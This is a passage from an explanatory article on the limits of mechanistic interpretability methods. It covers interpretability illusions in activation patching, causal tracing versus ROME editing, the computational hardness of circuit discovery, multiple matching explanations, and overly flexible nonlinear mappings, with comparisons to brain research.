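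Suppose the network runs on 1 and we patch in activity from 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, which no input produces, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and uses it to activate the dormant one. It therefore seems to have found where the network stores its input, even though it leaves the unit that carries the signal unchanged.

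The team then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, using prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

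Makelov's team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it has the desired effect, in this case making the model give the wrong name. The middle column below shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. At 100%, the model has no preference on average.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
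| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part the name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on activity that can't influence the output by itself. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 hidden dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on what it writes. When the team replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

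In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, objected to calling this an illusion. They showed that in the three-unit network, the test for illusions flags even the unit that carries the signal. Raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third unit's direction counts as disconnected. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

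Wu and colleagues also considered switching 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Makelov's team had defended its measure by pointing out that several components often share a task. If a model prefers the right name by 50.5% to 49.5%, a patch that lowers 50.5% to 50.25% removes half the preference without changing any answers, but three such shifts could together switch the answer. Wu's team also objected that, in a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov's team had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

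The counterexample shows that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test by itself, but it doesn't address the result with random weights. If a patch can work in a block that has learned nothing, its success in a trained block can't show what that block has learned. One could still describe the trained block as containing two signals that normally cancel. Makelov's team considered that possible but unlikely, because the same directions should exist in nearly every feed-forward block between two parts that communicate.

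The two teams largely agree about the residual stream, where Wu's team switched about 70% of the answers. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers contribute at a token, so a patch there is less likely to activate a pathway that the model doesn't use. Another useful check is to compare the patch with a patch of the whole component, as the first row of the table shows.

### Finding a fact and editing it

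In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find where a language model holds a fact. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer answers "France", then restores the original activity in a few layers and measures how far the probability of "France" recovers. Meng's team also developed ROME, which edits the weights of one feed-forward block to replace the fact with another. They used the tracing results to help choose the block.

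Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit. They edited 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the maximum possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (r = −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

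These percentages partly reflect ROME's high success rate, which averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last and so left little variation for tracing to explain. But the team found similar results with three other editing methods and with different tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than about 3 percentage points.

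Hase's team concluded that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is used to find where information is carried during a normal run, while editing is used to find where a change can override it. Suppose the blocks in layers 4 to 9 together add 5 to the score for "Paris". An edit to layer 15 that adds 10 to the score for "Rome" will change the answer but leave the original fact in layers 4 to 9.

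Makelov and colleagues later offered a more detailed explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction, and that intervention stops working if the disconnected part of the direction is removed. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a block that never held the fact. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the model stored the old one.

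In medicine, too, a good place to treat a problem needn't be where it began. The cells that die in Parkinson's disease are mostly in the substantia nigra, but surgeons usually place electrodes in other structures, such as the subthalamic nucleus.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Redundancy can make complete testing impractical. Suppose a researcher can silence any group of neurons in a network and check whether a behaviour survives. Suppose also that silencing fewer than half the neurons never stops the behaviour, silencing more than half always does, and silencing exactly half does for some groups but not others. If the result for one group of half the neurons can't be predicted from the results for other groups, a complete description requires testing every such group. That takes 184,756 tests for 20 neurons and about 138 billion for 40. Real networks are probably more regular, since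 the connections of 40 neurons could hardly encode 138 billion independent results.

A researcher who has the weights can look for a more efficient method than testing every group. Adolfi and colleagues asked how much computation such a method would need for multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks. In one version of the problem, the researcher must find a set of at most $u$ neurons that reproduces the network's output on a single input when all the other neurons are removed.

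This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds one in every network in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the network's size. Such a method would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding a circuit that works on all possible inputs is at least as hard, and even checking a candidate can be difficult. Finding a circuit remains hard even if the network is shallow or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest size.

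These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular language model is hard to analyse. Training might give networks a structure that makes them easier to analyse. Adolfi's team considers this possible but thinks the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often find circuits that are larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

One easier problem is to find a circuit that works and a single neuron it can't do without, even if the circuit also contains useless neurons. Adolfi's team proved that this can be done efficiently. One way is to put the neurons in any order and search for a number $k$ such that the first $k$ neurons suffice but the first $k-1$ don't. Such a number must exist if all the neurons together produce the behaviour and no neuron does so alone. Halving the search range at each step would find it in about 19 tests for the 458,752 MLP neurons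 of Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers can also check a small group of neurons for redundancy, as with the six neurons for "an", although even 30 neurons have about a billion combinations. They can translate some of the hard problems into logic puzzles that existing programs handle well in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. These approaches are compatible with the hardness results, which rule out only a method that is fast on every network (assuming P ≠ NP).

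### Several explanations for one network

Even with unlimited computing power, researchers wouldn't always find a single circuit. In the redundant network with units A and B, either unit alone reproduces the output, so there are two smallest circuits. Under a widely used set of criteria, a circuit should reproduce the behaviour, include everything that contributes to it and contain nothing unnecessary. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván found that a circuit can meet the formal versions of all three criteria while containing a smaller circuit that also meets them.

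The same network can also match several algorithms. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Researchers usually test this by patching the network and counting how often its output matches the algorithm's.

Suppose a network's hidden units contain three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and its output is their sum. One algorithm for this computes $x+y$ and then adds $z$, while another computes $y+z$ and then adds $x$. A researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and patches in activity from (4, 5, 7).

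| Algorithm | Direction patched | Algorithm predicts | Network gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ first | $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 |
| $y+z$ first | $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 1 + 12 = 13 | 13 |

Both algorithms would match the network on every such patch, yet the network adds all three numbers in one step and never computes either partial sum separately. The researcher has two accurate descriptions of the network despite knowing everything about it, whereas a correlation between two brain regions is ambiguous because information about unrecorded neurons is missing.

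Maxime Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the problem more systematically in 2025, using networks that compute logical functions and are small enough for the team to list all the candidate explanations. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match the network in several places. Larger networks may behave differently, and testing more behaviours could exclude some candidates. Méloux's team also questioned whether an explanation has to be unique. A researcher who wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that does so reliably, but that reliability isn't enough to establish which steps the model takes.

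### Mappings that fit any algorithm

In the example with three numbers, each variable corresponds to a direction, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows a variable to be any nonlinear function of the network's activity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on these functions.

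The proof rests on two main assumptions. The first is that different inputs produce different activity in the hidden layers. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the input from the activity, carry out the algorithm on that input and present the results as the network's variables. The second is that some pattern of activity can produce each possible output. When the researcher changes a variable, the mapping has to convert it back into activity that leads to the right output, and this assumption ensures that such activity exists. The mapping can therefore perform all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

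Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. With a nonlinear mapping, they matched untrained Pythia models, which had random weights, to an algorithm for the task with 100% agreement. They could also match the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found apparently active voxels when they didn't correct for the thousands of tests they had run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after this study. An AI model with random weights can serve as a similar control, since a method that finds a meaningful algorithm in it could find one in any model.

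The theorem no longer applies if researchers allow only linear mappings, and Sutter's team found that the mapping needed for perfect agreement became simpler as training progressed. So a simple mapping to a trained model can still be informative, especially if an equally simple one fails on a random model. Deciding how much complexity to allow is difficult, because models may store some information nonlinearly, which a linear mapping would miss. Linear mappings also don't solve the other problems, since both algorithms for adding three numbers used linear directions, and so did the patches that opened dormant pathways.

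### Problems that come with precise control

Brain researchers face most of these problems too, usually with fewer ways to check for them.

| Problem | In brain research | A possible check in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural states | A pulse or electrode can make many cells fire together | Use values from other texts |
| Compensation | Other tissue may take over, at once or over months | Hold later layers at their original values |
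| Redundancy | Nobody can lesion every combination of regions | Ablate groups of units together |
| Several matching explanations | The same problem, with most neurons unrecorded | Test more behaviours and interventions |
| Dormant pathways | Would require setting one exact combination of many cells | Patch the whole component; repeat with random weights |
| Mappings that are too flexible | Possible when decoding activity, but not when writing it back | Limit the mapping; repeat with random weights |

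The amount of computation needed to find circuits is also a problem for both neuroscience and AI interpretability. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that understanding cognition through its circuits would remain computationally hard even if researchers overcame many other obstacles, and that approximation doesn't avoid this difficulty.

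Dormant pathways and overly flexible mappings are different because they arise from the precision that makes models easier to study. Patching a direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block means changing thousands of neurons by exact amounts while leaving every other direction alone, which a magnetic pulse can't do. In studies where these two problems arise, the researcher also has a computer search a huge number of possible interventions for one that gives the desired output, rather than choosing a unit in advance and seeing what happens. Brain researchers will need the same checks if optical methods eventually give them similar control over large numbers of cells.
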